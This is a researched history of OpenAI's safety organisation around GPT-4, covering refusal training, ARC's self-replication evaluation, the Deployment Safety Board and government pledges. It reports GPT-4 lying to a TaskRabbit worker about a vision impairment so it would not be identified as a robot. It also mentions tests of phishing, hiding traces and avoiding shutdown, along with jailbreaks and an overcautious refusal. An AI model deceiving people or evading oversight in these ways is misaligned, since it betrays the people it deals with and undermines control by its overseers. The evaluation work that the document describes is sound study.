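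OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions. It asked them how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between AI companies lowers safety standards and brings powerful systems sooner. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter publicity strategy than GPT-3's. Governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is among those credited for this work. OpenAI published the forecast and launched GPT-4 without the further delay. It may have had good reasons, and it called its forecasting method experimental, but the episode fits the policy group's advisory role.

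### Training the model to refuse

The GPT-4 system card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch to be more helpful and less harmful. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, GPT-4-early offered some ideas, while GPT-4-launch refused. The early version could also be too cautious. It refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version disapproved of smoking but suggested discounts and duty-free shops.

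Ordinary RLHF had not removed either fault. Where OpenAI's instructions to its labelers were vague, the reward model could end up favoring harmful answers or needless refusals. OpenAI's remedy was the rule-based reward model, in which GPT-4 itself grades answers against written rules. It works like this:

1. Staff write a rubric for one kind of content. In a published example, the rubric asks whether an answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains anything harmful. It then offers options lettered from A to R.
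2. The model in training answers a prompt that OpenAI knows to be a request for something harmful, such as instructions for making a poisonous gas.
3. The GPT-4 grader receives the answer and the rubric, and sometimes the prompt, and picks a letter. A bare apology with a statement that the model can't help gets an A.
4. The training software turns the letter into a reward, which it combines with the ordinary reward model's score.
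5. On prompts known to be harmless, the software rewards answers that are not refusals.

In its simplest form, the combined reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r + w\,g,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward model's score, $g$ the grade from the rubric and $w$ a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary reward model gives full instructions for the gas a score of 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. Let $g$ be +1 for a proper refusal and −1 for harmful content. The refusal then totals $0.5 + w$ and the instructions total $2.0 - w$, so training favors the refusal only if $w$ is above 0.75. OpenAI calculated weights to override such unwanted preferences. It also rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons in the ordinary reward model's training data.

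A model trained this way could learn to refuse anything that mentions gas. To prevent this, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones as similar as possible to the originals. A question about producing a poisonous gas might become one about which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The grader then checked that the model answered these requests.

Rule-based reward models let staff change a refusal policy by editing a page-long rubric instead of collecting thousands of new rankings. But a rubric covers only the cases its writers have thought of, and the grader may miss the same problems as the model it grades. "Jailbreaks", prompts written to get around the model's training, still worked on GPT-4-launch. It could also fail on direct requests. When a tester asked for an antisemitic sentence that Twitter would not take down, it replied with a first-person statement of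 dislike for followers of Judaism.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On sensitive subjects such as medicine and self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. It produced toxic text 0.73% of the time when given sentence openings from a public test set, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These were large improvements, but they don't measure how much the seven months of safety work achieved. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 mixes the effect of the safety training with that of a more capable model. To separate the two, OpenAI would have needed the same figures for GPT-4-early, and the side-by-side answers from the early and launch versions were hand-picked. OpenAI also built its internal tests around the kinds of content it was training the model to refuse, so GPT-4 probably did better on them than on harms nobody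 had targeted.

### The self-replication test

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, so a sufficiently capable system might seek them whatever its task. ARC's testers included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on human feedback at OpenAI.

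A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code it wrote, let it reason step by step and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC tested parts of this separately by having GPT-4 attempt a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make high-level plans, hide its traces and hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

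In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 could evidently deceive someone to complete one step of a task, but it was ineffective at the whole job of replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

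The test had serious limits, which OpenAI stated in the card. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for these tasks, although that might have made it better at them. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably, but it launched GPT-4 without waiting for either. In October 2023, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) described the result more confidently. It reported ARC's conclusion that the model was unlikely to be able to replicate itself but did not mention the need for more tests.

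ARC's evaluation team, by then independent and called METR, later published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It defined the ability being tested as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges "in the wild". GPT-4-launch completed three more of the study's tasks than GPT-4-early, so the versions did differ, as OpenAI had suspected. Without fine-tuning, though, it still seemed highly unlikely that ordinary users could bring either version close to replicating itself. The study supported OpenAI's conclusion, but OpenAI had reached it before anyone had run the tests that could have disproved it.

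### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, was responsible for formal approval. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which Microsoft wrote for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, gives the fullest description of the board. It dates the board's processes to 2021, before any law or public pledge required them. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model above one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff gave the board detailed documents, which Microsoft calls "artefacts", recording how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Where appropriate, these documents covered adversarial testing and outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed its own products separately and could add further safeguards.

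According to OpenAI, the DSB had to approve either company's decision to deploy such a model, but it had no role in earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. OpenAI could therefore create a dangerous model without the DSB's approval. That would matter if the danger came from theft or internal use, since both can happen before launch.

Neither company's description gives the thresholds or names the board's members. The descriptions also differ on how much the board had done by late 2023. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. They could both be right if GPT-4 came first and the board reviewed other models between March and October, but this is a guess because Microsoft did not name the other models.

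If OpenAI was right about GPT-4, the DSB existed for more than a year before it had a model to review. ChatGPT also fell below the threshold despite its large audience, because the threshold was based on capability and didn't account for the number of users.

### What Microsoft tested in India

The public first learned of Microsoft's tests in India through user complaints. By late November 2022, users were describing problems with a Bing chatbot on a Microsoft support forum, according to Futurism. Semafor reported that the chatbot had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and that the customer service representative who replied seemed to have no idea what the complaint was about. Journalists noticed these posts only in February 2023, after Microsoft had launched the chatbot in the West. By then it had told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney and that it was in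 love with him, according to Fortune (2023). A Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the chatbot earlier.

None of that establishes which model the chatbot was running or whether anyone had approved it. Kokotajlo discussed both points in a June 2024 New York Times article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, which the NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. He also said the board found out through reports of Bing's strange behavior and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

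Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. "Predecessor" is an odd word here, because Microsoft's policy document dates the DSB's processes to 2021. Perhaps the companies had a review procedure from 2021 and later turned it into a board. In any case, an approval in early 2023 could not have covered a test in 2022.

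Microsoft may later have reversed its denial. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in India and bypassed the joint board. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that, after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4. This would be the best evidence available, since it would contradict Microsoft's earlier denial, but Madhyamam's article is short and second-hand and does not quote the confirmation.

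According to the same account, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both statements can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly.

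Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because the company would need safety processes that people reliably followed once the technology became more powerful.

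Campbell was probably right on both points. An insulting chatbot does limited damage, and GPT-4 failed ARC's replication test. But OpenAI had begun recruiting the outside experts only in August, and the users in India were using the chatbot while OpenAI was still working on its safeguards. The review was meant to find out how dangerous GPT-4 was, so nobody could have been sure that autumn.

The test very likely took place, and it likely used GPT-4 without the DSB's prior approval. The published accounts are not fully independent. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Campbell may have heard it from the same people. None of the accounts comes from a DSB member.

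### What the directors were told

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit was separate from the DSB and had the power to dismiss Altman. It dismissed him in November 2023, though he was back within days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later described how little they had known about the company's launches.

Toner's best-known complaint was that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," as she said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). She also said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and in some cases lied to them. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), she said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, who became board chair after the crisis, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and that the company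 remained focused on its mission, but neither point addresses whether the directors had known about ChatGPT.

A more specific complaint concerned the DSB. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell them about the test in India. Both claims appear in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who had long sided with the directors, called Hagey's article by far the best-researched account of the firing. According to Madhyamam Online, McCauley heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

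The complaint about the enhancements is more serious than the one about ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT did not need the DSB's approval, and a chief executive might have believed in good faith that a new interface for an existing kind of model was not worth the directors' time. That was a poor judgment in hindsight, but it did not require breaking a safety rule. If the claim about the enhancements is correct, Altman misinformed the directors about whether a safety check had taken place. However, he may have misunderstood the DSB's decision, and Hagey relied on insiders who had reason to defend the firing. The DSB's records could settle the question, but they are not public.

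At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that something similar had happened with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to The Mendocino Voice, he claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's side, testified that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it. McCauley testified from her own experience that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

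### Where the arrangement was weak

The improvised testing of dangerous capabilities is the best-documented weakness, because OpenAI described it in the system card. The most serious test, ARC's check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, used early versions of the model that ARC could not fine-tune. OpenAI also had not published what it would do if the result was bad. The DSB could presumably have refused to approve the launch, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had announced what level of ability would require a refusal.

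The credits show that responsibility for safety was spread among many people. Whether this made GPT-4 less safe can only be inferred. No known failure of the model came from one group assuming that another had dealt with a problem, and the experts' findings reached the people who trained the refusals. The arrangement more probably reduced speed and accountability, because coordinating so many people takes time and nobody below the executives was clearly responsible for the whole when something went wrong. OpenAI had seven months for GPT-4, which may have hidden a problem that a faster release would have exposed.

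The evidence that Microsoft could bypass the DSB is good but comes mostly from former employees and directors. It is less clear why the board did not respond more strongly. Perhaps it had no power over a test that Microsoft had already started, or its members may have thought a small trial did not matter. They may also have been reluctant to confront a partner that was investing billions in OpenAI. Merging OpenAI's safety teams would not have solved any of these problems, because the dispute was between two companies.

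OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it had "learned valuable lessons" from the DSB's review of GPT-4 and would use them to design its Preparedness Framework. It did not say what the lessons were.

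## Government commitments and the UK summit, May to November 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without needing any government's approval. Less than two months later Altman was at the White House, and by November OpenAI had made eight pledges to the American government and written an account of its safety policies for the British one. OpenAI announced two of its three new safety teams in the same months. Governments may have prompted the regrouping, though the dates support this explanation better for Preparedness than for Superalignment.

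| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 22 May | OpenAI publishes a post on governing superintelligence |
| 5 July | OpenAI announces Superalignment |
| 21 July | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments |
| 26 July | Four of them announce the Frontier Model Forum |
| September | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (on the 19th), and the UK asks companies for their safety policies |
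| 26 October | OpenAI answers the UK and announces Preparedness |
| 1–2 November | The UK holds its AI Safety Summit |

### From a White House meeting to draft pledges

In May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023) readout, they discussed how companies could be more open about their systems and how to test those systems and protect them from attackers. The chief executives agreed that AI needed more safeguards but promised only to continue the discussions.

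The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman proposed a much stricter measure to the Senate subcommittee, an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a longer-term case for oversight in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capabilities. They also wanted an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They said that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question that still had to be solved.

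The post also suggested that companies could voluntarily start doing what such an agency might one day require. It opposed licenses and audits for less capable models, on the grounds that the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The July commitments were likewise voluntary, and their rules for particular models applied only to future ones. This doesn't prove that OpenAI secured those terms, since every company in the talks had reason to prefer pledges that exempted its current products.

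The talks had begun by 9 June. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) quotes the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, as saying that officials and companies were working on commitments "right now". Officials had chosen voluntary commitments partly because they worried that regulation would be too slow.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

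On testing, the companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major public release of a new model. The testers had to give significant attention to five subjects:

- whether the model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps people find or exploit software flaws
- what it can do when connected to tools, including physical equipment
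- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Under the commitments, a company would have to check whether its next model gives working instructions for a poisonous gas. GPT-4 was exempt because the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then available.

The companies agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities, trust and safety risks, and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for this purpose.

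In the research pledge, the companies prioritized societal risks, especially bias, discrimination and privacy, and made a general promise to advance AI safety research. The testing pledge also included research on interpretability and on making models harder to misuse. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on new models, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

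For OpenAI, the testing pledge was largely a promise to do again what it had done for GPT-4.

Under the pledges, a company had to report its tests but didn't have to decide in advance which result would stop a release. The testing pledge also applied only to public releases, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without breaking the pledge. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called for deadlines, audits and monitoring.

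The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering much the same issues came into force. But Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) pointed out that bills then before Congress went much further, and that the pledges could become an excuse for delaying those bills. Voluntary standards still appealed to later governments, and in July 2026 TNW (2026) reported that a new set was under discussion in Washington, which companies could decline to join without penalty.

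### No rules about teams

None of the eight commitments requires a company to have a particular team, executive or reporting line. The closest wording is in the research pledge, where companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". This implies that such teams exist but does not specify their size, powers or place in the company. The security pledge deals more directly with internal management. It limits access to unreleased weights to staff who need it and calls for a program to detect insider threats, but neither measure affects how a company divides its safety research.

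OpenAI's later conduct fits this reading. According to The Information, OpenAI was replacing its trust and safety division by December despite its pledge to empower such teams, and it later changed its teams again. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* listed preparedness, safety and alignment research, and platform safety teams, but did not mention Superalignment.

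*Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI's statement on joining the commitments, doesn't mention teams either. In it, OpenAI promised to "continue to invest" in research that could inform regulation, such as methods for assessing potentially dangerous capabilities. Preparedness took on this work three months later. The statement suggests that OpenAI already considered the work part of its research in July, although a company signing public pledges has reason to present them as things it was already doing.

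### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the commitments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier models. The heads of all four companies had attended the May meeting. e-Discovery Team's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* (2023) gives the date as 26 July but counts five founders, whereas OpenAI names four. Meta and Amazon joined later.

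By late October, OpenAI had started a working group in the Forum on how AI laboratories could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities. If one laboratory found that its model could explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, it could alert the others without publishing the details.

The Forum matches the July text more closely than any of OpenAI's teams do, because the companies had promised to "establish or join" a body of this kind. But four competitors can hardly have planned, negotiated and announced it in five days. They probably prepared it during the talks, and the pledge may have described a body they already planned to create. The same caution applies to OpenAI's team announcements, because a company decides to form a team some time before announcing it.

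### Anthropic's policy and the British request

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) addressed the question that the July commitments had left open. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explained the general idea that a developer should keep its protective measures ahead of its models' dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to increase the risk from bioweapons. The developer decides beforehand which capabilities would require which safeguards, and it doesn't go further until those safeguards are ready.

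Such a promise can put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors don't make it too. Anthropic gave this collective action problem as its reason for later changing its policy, which had committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

The British government was interested in the same idea. In September its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies ahead of the summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes this as a company stating in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause.

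Like the White House, the British government did not ask companies how they divided their staff. In a guide to its nine areas, it said that organizations were best placed to judge which practices applied to them. Six companies' answers were published on 27 October, and Inflection's was added later.

Microsoft noted in its answer that many of the nine areas related to the July commitments. The table compares the two lists and adds what OpenAI reported. Some of the matches are judgment calls.

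| British area | Related July commitment | What OpenAI reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | None | A policy in development, and the Deployment Safety Board |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Testing | Tests of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, and an open call for outside testers |
| Reporting and information sharing | Public reports; information sharing | New system cards for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features |
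| Security of model weights | Security | No weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and outside audits |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Rewards for reporting flaws | Rewards of $200 to $20,000, and the Forum's working group |
| Marking AI-generated material | Marking images and sound | A tool for recognizing DALL-E 3 images, still in internal testing |
| Research on risks | Research | Superalignment and Preparedness |
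| Monitoring of misuse | Information sharing, in part | Investigations after release |
| Controls on training data | None | Filters, and ways for websites to opt out |

The most important gap in the July commitments is capability scaling, the topic under which OpenAI described the policy that Preparedness would write. The White House had not asked for such a policy, so the British request and Anthropic's example are more likely outside influences on it.

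### What OpenAI wrote for the summit

OpenAI published its answer on the day that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute. In the section on capability scaling, OpenAI wrote that it was setting up Preparedness, and listed Safety Systems and Superalignment among its existing efforts. In the section on research, it wrote that it was "creating two new teams: Superalignment and Preparedness". Superalignment was 16 weeks old, so it could reasonably be called either existing or new. OpenAI described Safety Systems only as existing work and gave no starting date for it.

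OpenAI gave this research section a broader title than the July pledge had, covering "societal, safety, and security risks". The pledge had focused on bias, discrimination and privacy. Neither new team worked mainly on those subjects, so the pledge covered them only through its general promise to advance AI safety research. That promise was broad enough to cover almost any safety team, including one OpenAI had founded years earlier.

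The commitments had a clearer effect on the testing of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's first major model release after it signed them. The company reported that, "within the scope of our voluntary commitments", testers had checked whether the image generator could produce diagrams and visual instructions for making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate on these subjects, the model refused some requests, and an attacker would still need further access and materials. OpenAI might have run this test anyway, since it had tested GPT-4 for similar risks.

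At the time of the summit, the policy that Preparedness was writing was called the Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). Microsoft's answer and OpenAI's Preparedness announcement both use that name. By 6 December OpenAI was calling it the "Preparedness Framework", and on 18 December it published a first version under that title. A copy of the summit document also has the newer name, so OpenAI must have edited the text after the summit. The original wording of its note on the name appears in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a critique from a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AGI.

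In both versions of the note, OpenAI said it avoided the term "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. InstructGPT had been a modest example. This is an objection to the name more than to the idea, since responsible scaling as METR described it also depends on what a model can do, whatever its size. OpenAI may simply have disliked using a competitor's label. When the framework came out, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced it as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy "though they don't call it that".

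Anthropic's policy therefore probably influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI knew of the idea, explained why it was using another name, and wrote that the Deployment Safety Board had some of the features people discussed in connection with such policies. Anthropic's example is less likely to have led OpenAI to create the team, because five weeks is a short time to plan a team and find its leader.

Outside reviewers marked OpenAI down because it had not yet published the policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers with 42 practices that the British government recommended. A group of 15 people gave an answer two points if it met a practice, one if it might have and none if it did not. Anthropic scored 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI had announced a team but had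 not clarified whether it would set risk thresholds, require further safeguards at each one or prepare to pause.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. MIRI's Nate Soares placed OpenAI's answer slightly behind Anthropic's, and Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought the two were about equally good. Soares would still have given every company an F. He wanted independent actuaries, rather than the companies themselves, to estimate the risks each company was creating. He also asked what governments would do if tests revealed a danger that nobody could fix while smaller developers were catching up, which neither the July commitments nor the British request specified.

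The summit took place at Bletchley Park. China was among the countries that signed its declaration. South Korea and France were to host two more summits. *On the UK Summit*, a LessWrong post, criticized the declaration for neglecting existential risk but praised the push for company safety policies as substantive.

### Did governments cause the regrouping?

Governments could have caused OpenAI to form a team it would not otherwise have formed, led it to form a team sooner than it would have, or given it an occasion to announce a team it was forming anyway.

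It is very unlikely that government pressure led OpenAI to create the Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team 16 days before the July commitments, although talks had begun by early June, so the timing alone doesn't rule out government influence. But the May meeting was about transparency, testing and security, which had little to do with aligning a superintelligence. In the announcement, OpenAI gave technical reasons for the team, mainly the limits of human supervision, and did not mention the talks. The team's central idea, an automated alignment researcher, was already in the company's August 2022 plan.

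The public debate may have hastened the creation of Superalignment, but there is little evidence that it did. In both the May post and the July announcement, Sutskever and his co-authors presented the governance of superintelligence and the technical problem of making it safe as separate needs. The debate may have encouraged OpenAI's leaders to act on both at once. It is just as likely that the post and the team both came from the leaders' own expectations about AI, since they thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. OpenAI did not use the July commitments to announce Superalignment, and connected the team with them only in October.

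The case for government influence on Preparedness is much stronger. OpenAI announced the team together with its answer to the British government, and opened the announcement with the July commitments and the summit. The team had no finished policy yet and published one almost eight weeks later. OpenAI very probably chose the date to fit the summit, although it was also recruiting for the team and may have announced it early for that reason.

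It is harder to show that governments created Preparedness. Three of its four initial risk areas (weapons, hacking and self-replication) were also on the July list of subjects for testing, but the GPT-4 tests had already covered all three, so the overlap may come from those tests rather than from the commitments. The fourth area, persuasion, was not on the July list and came from OpenAI's earlier policy research.

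In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December that OpenAI had launched its Preparedness team because AI development was accelerating across the industry. He mentioned the July commitments only near the end, describing the company's safety efforts as "one more way" of meeting them. He had good reason to emphasize the commitments to senators, so it is significant that he did not present them as the cause. But companies also like to appear to act on their own initiative. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI similarly described new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken".

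On this evidence, governments very probably influenced when OpenAI announced Preparedness and may have hastened its formation. The summit gave OpenAI a deadline for describing how it would handle dangerous capabilities, and announcing a team with a leader was a stronger response than promising to consider the problem. There is no sign that governments influenced Safety Systems. OpenAI did not link that team's creation to any commitment, and the July rules on particular models excluded GPT-4 and the company's other products at the time.

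Internal records could settle the matter for Preparedness, because each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Effect of governments | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| They created the team | The first proposal came after the talks began and gave government demands as the reason |
| They hastened it | The proposal was older, but OpenAI brought forward its approval, budget or hiring once governments became involved |
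| They gave an occasion to announce it | Approval and hiring followed the original plan, and only the date of the announcement changed |

Drafts of the July commitments would also help, because they could show whether the list of dangerous capabilities came from officials or from companies that were already testing for them. The most useful date would be when OpenAI decided to put Mądry in charge. If it decided before May, governments can't have prompted the team's creation. If it decided only after the British request in September, it would be much harder to believe that the summit was merely an occasion to announce the team.

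## How the three teams were formed, July to December 2023

OpenAI formed its three safety teams over several months. It announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023 and Preparedness on 26 October. Safety Systems had no launch of its own, but it had a head by mid-August. The picture of three parallel teams comes from a diagram that OpenAI published in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

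Superalignment was mostly the old alignment team with a new goal. Safety Systems combined several kinds of existing work under one manager, and Preparedness was largely new.

### Superalignment

Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the Superalignment team together with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who made its work his core research focus. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the problem and 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

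They meant to build the automated alignment researcher of the August 2022 plan, with roughly human-level ability, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The new announcement set out three steps for making such a system and deciding whether to trust it:

1. Researchers train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems help with the grading, and the researchers study how far good behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
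2. They examine the trained system with software that searches for problematic behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. They test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether it catches them.

For the third step, researchers might train a model to hide a small error in every chemical procedure it writes, then check whether their searches find it. Finding the error would be some evidence that the searches work, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. If the searches missed it, the researchers could put little trust in a clean result for the automated researcher. The step at least addresses critics' objection to the 2022 plan, that the most dangerous failures would stay hidden during training.

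OpenAI named only the two leaders and wrote that researchers and engineers from "our previous alignment team" were joining them, along with people from elsewhere in the company. Leike tweeted that most of the old team had moved over, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on GPT-2 and InstructGPT, was probably one of them. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, lists him with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others who worked on the long-term risks of AI and left in 2024, but she doesn't name their teams. OpenAI also wanted machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, because it considered alignment fundamentally a machine learning problem.

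The announcement described Superalignment as an addition to the work others at OpenAI were already doing on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance on AI. In July 2023, then, the company publicly divided its safety work into superintelligence and everything else.

### Safety Systems

Lilian Weng got the job of organizing much of the rest. She says that after GPT-4 launched, OpenAI asked her to centralize its safety work. According to Rafieyan's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, she had joined the company in 2018 after working as a data scientist and software engineer at Facebook, Dropbox and Affirm. She had also co-written the paper on the moderation classifier and led applied research for GPT-4, so she knew both product and research.

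Weng must have become OpenAI's "head of safety systems" between 14 March, when GPT-4 came out, and 15 August, when The Verge quoted her under that title. OpenAI was then promoting GPT-4 as a tool for content moderation, and Weng spoke for the company on the subject, although she led a different team from trust and safety. She said she wanted to see more people run their trust and safety work this way. Dave Willner had announced in July that he was leaving trust and safety, and OpenAI was looking for a successor.

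The best document on the origins of Safety Systems is an OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, which describes the team as building on "many years of our practical alignment work and applied safety efforts". The engineer would build software to detect abuse and moderate content, respond to incidents on the platform, and work with researchers on measuring and improving how well models follow human values. Before 2023, these duties would have involved at least three groups.

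This seems to conflict with Leike's tweet, because if most of the alignment team went to Superalignment, it is unclear who brought the practical alignment work to Safety Systems. Most likely, much of that work had already moved out of Leike's team. Paul Christiano recalled that the effort to apply human feedback to OpenAI's products, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, later became a separate team. The advertisement also refers to earlier work, not to the people who did it, so Safety Systems may have inherited the methods without many of the researchers.

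Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The GPT-4 credits name him as a leader of the work on refusals. In 2024 he succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems.

Later advertisements give the names of some subteams:

- Model Safety Research, which appears in OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, worked on making models behave safely in precisely the way OpenAI intended. This continued the kind of work that had produced GPT-4's rule-based rewards.
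- Safety Reasoning Research developed moderation models, among other things, according to OpenAI. Its closest ancestor was the classifier of August 2022.
- Safety Engineering appears in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering*. Its name suggests that it built the software the other subteams relied on.

Weng may not have had all of these subteams in 2023, because the advertisements describe the team at a later stage.

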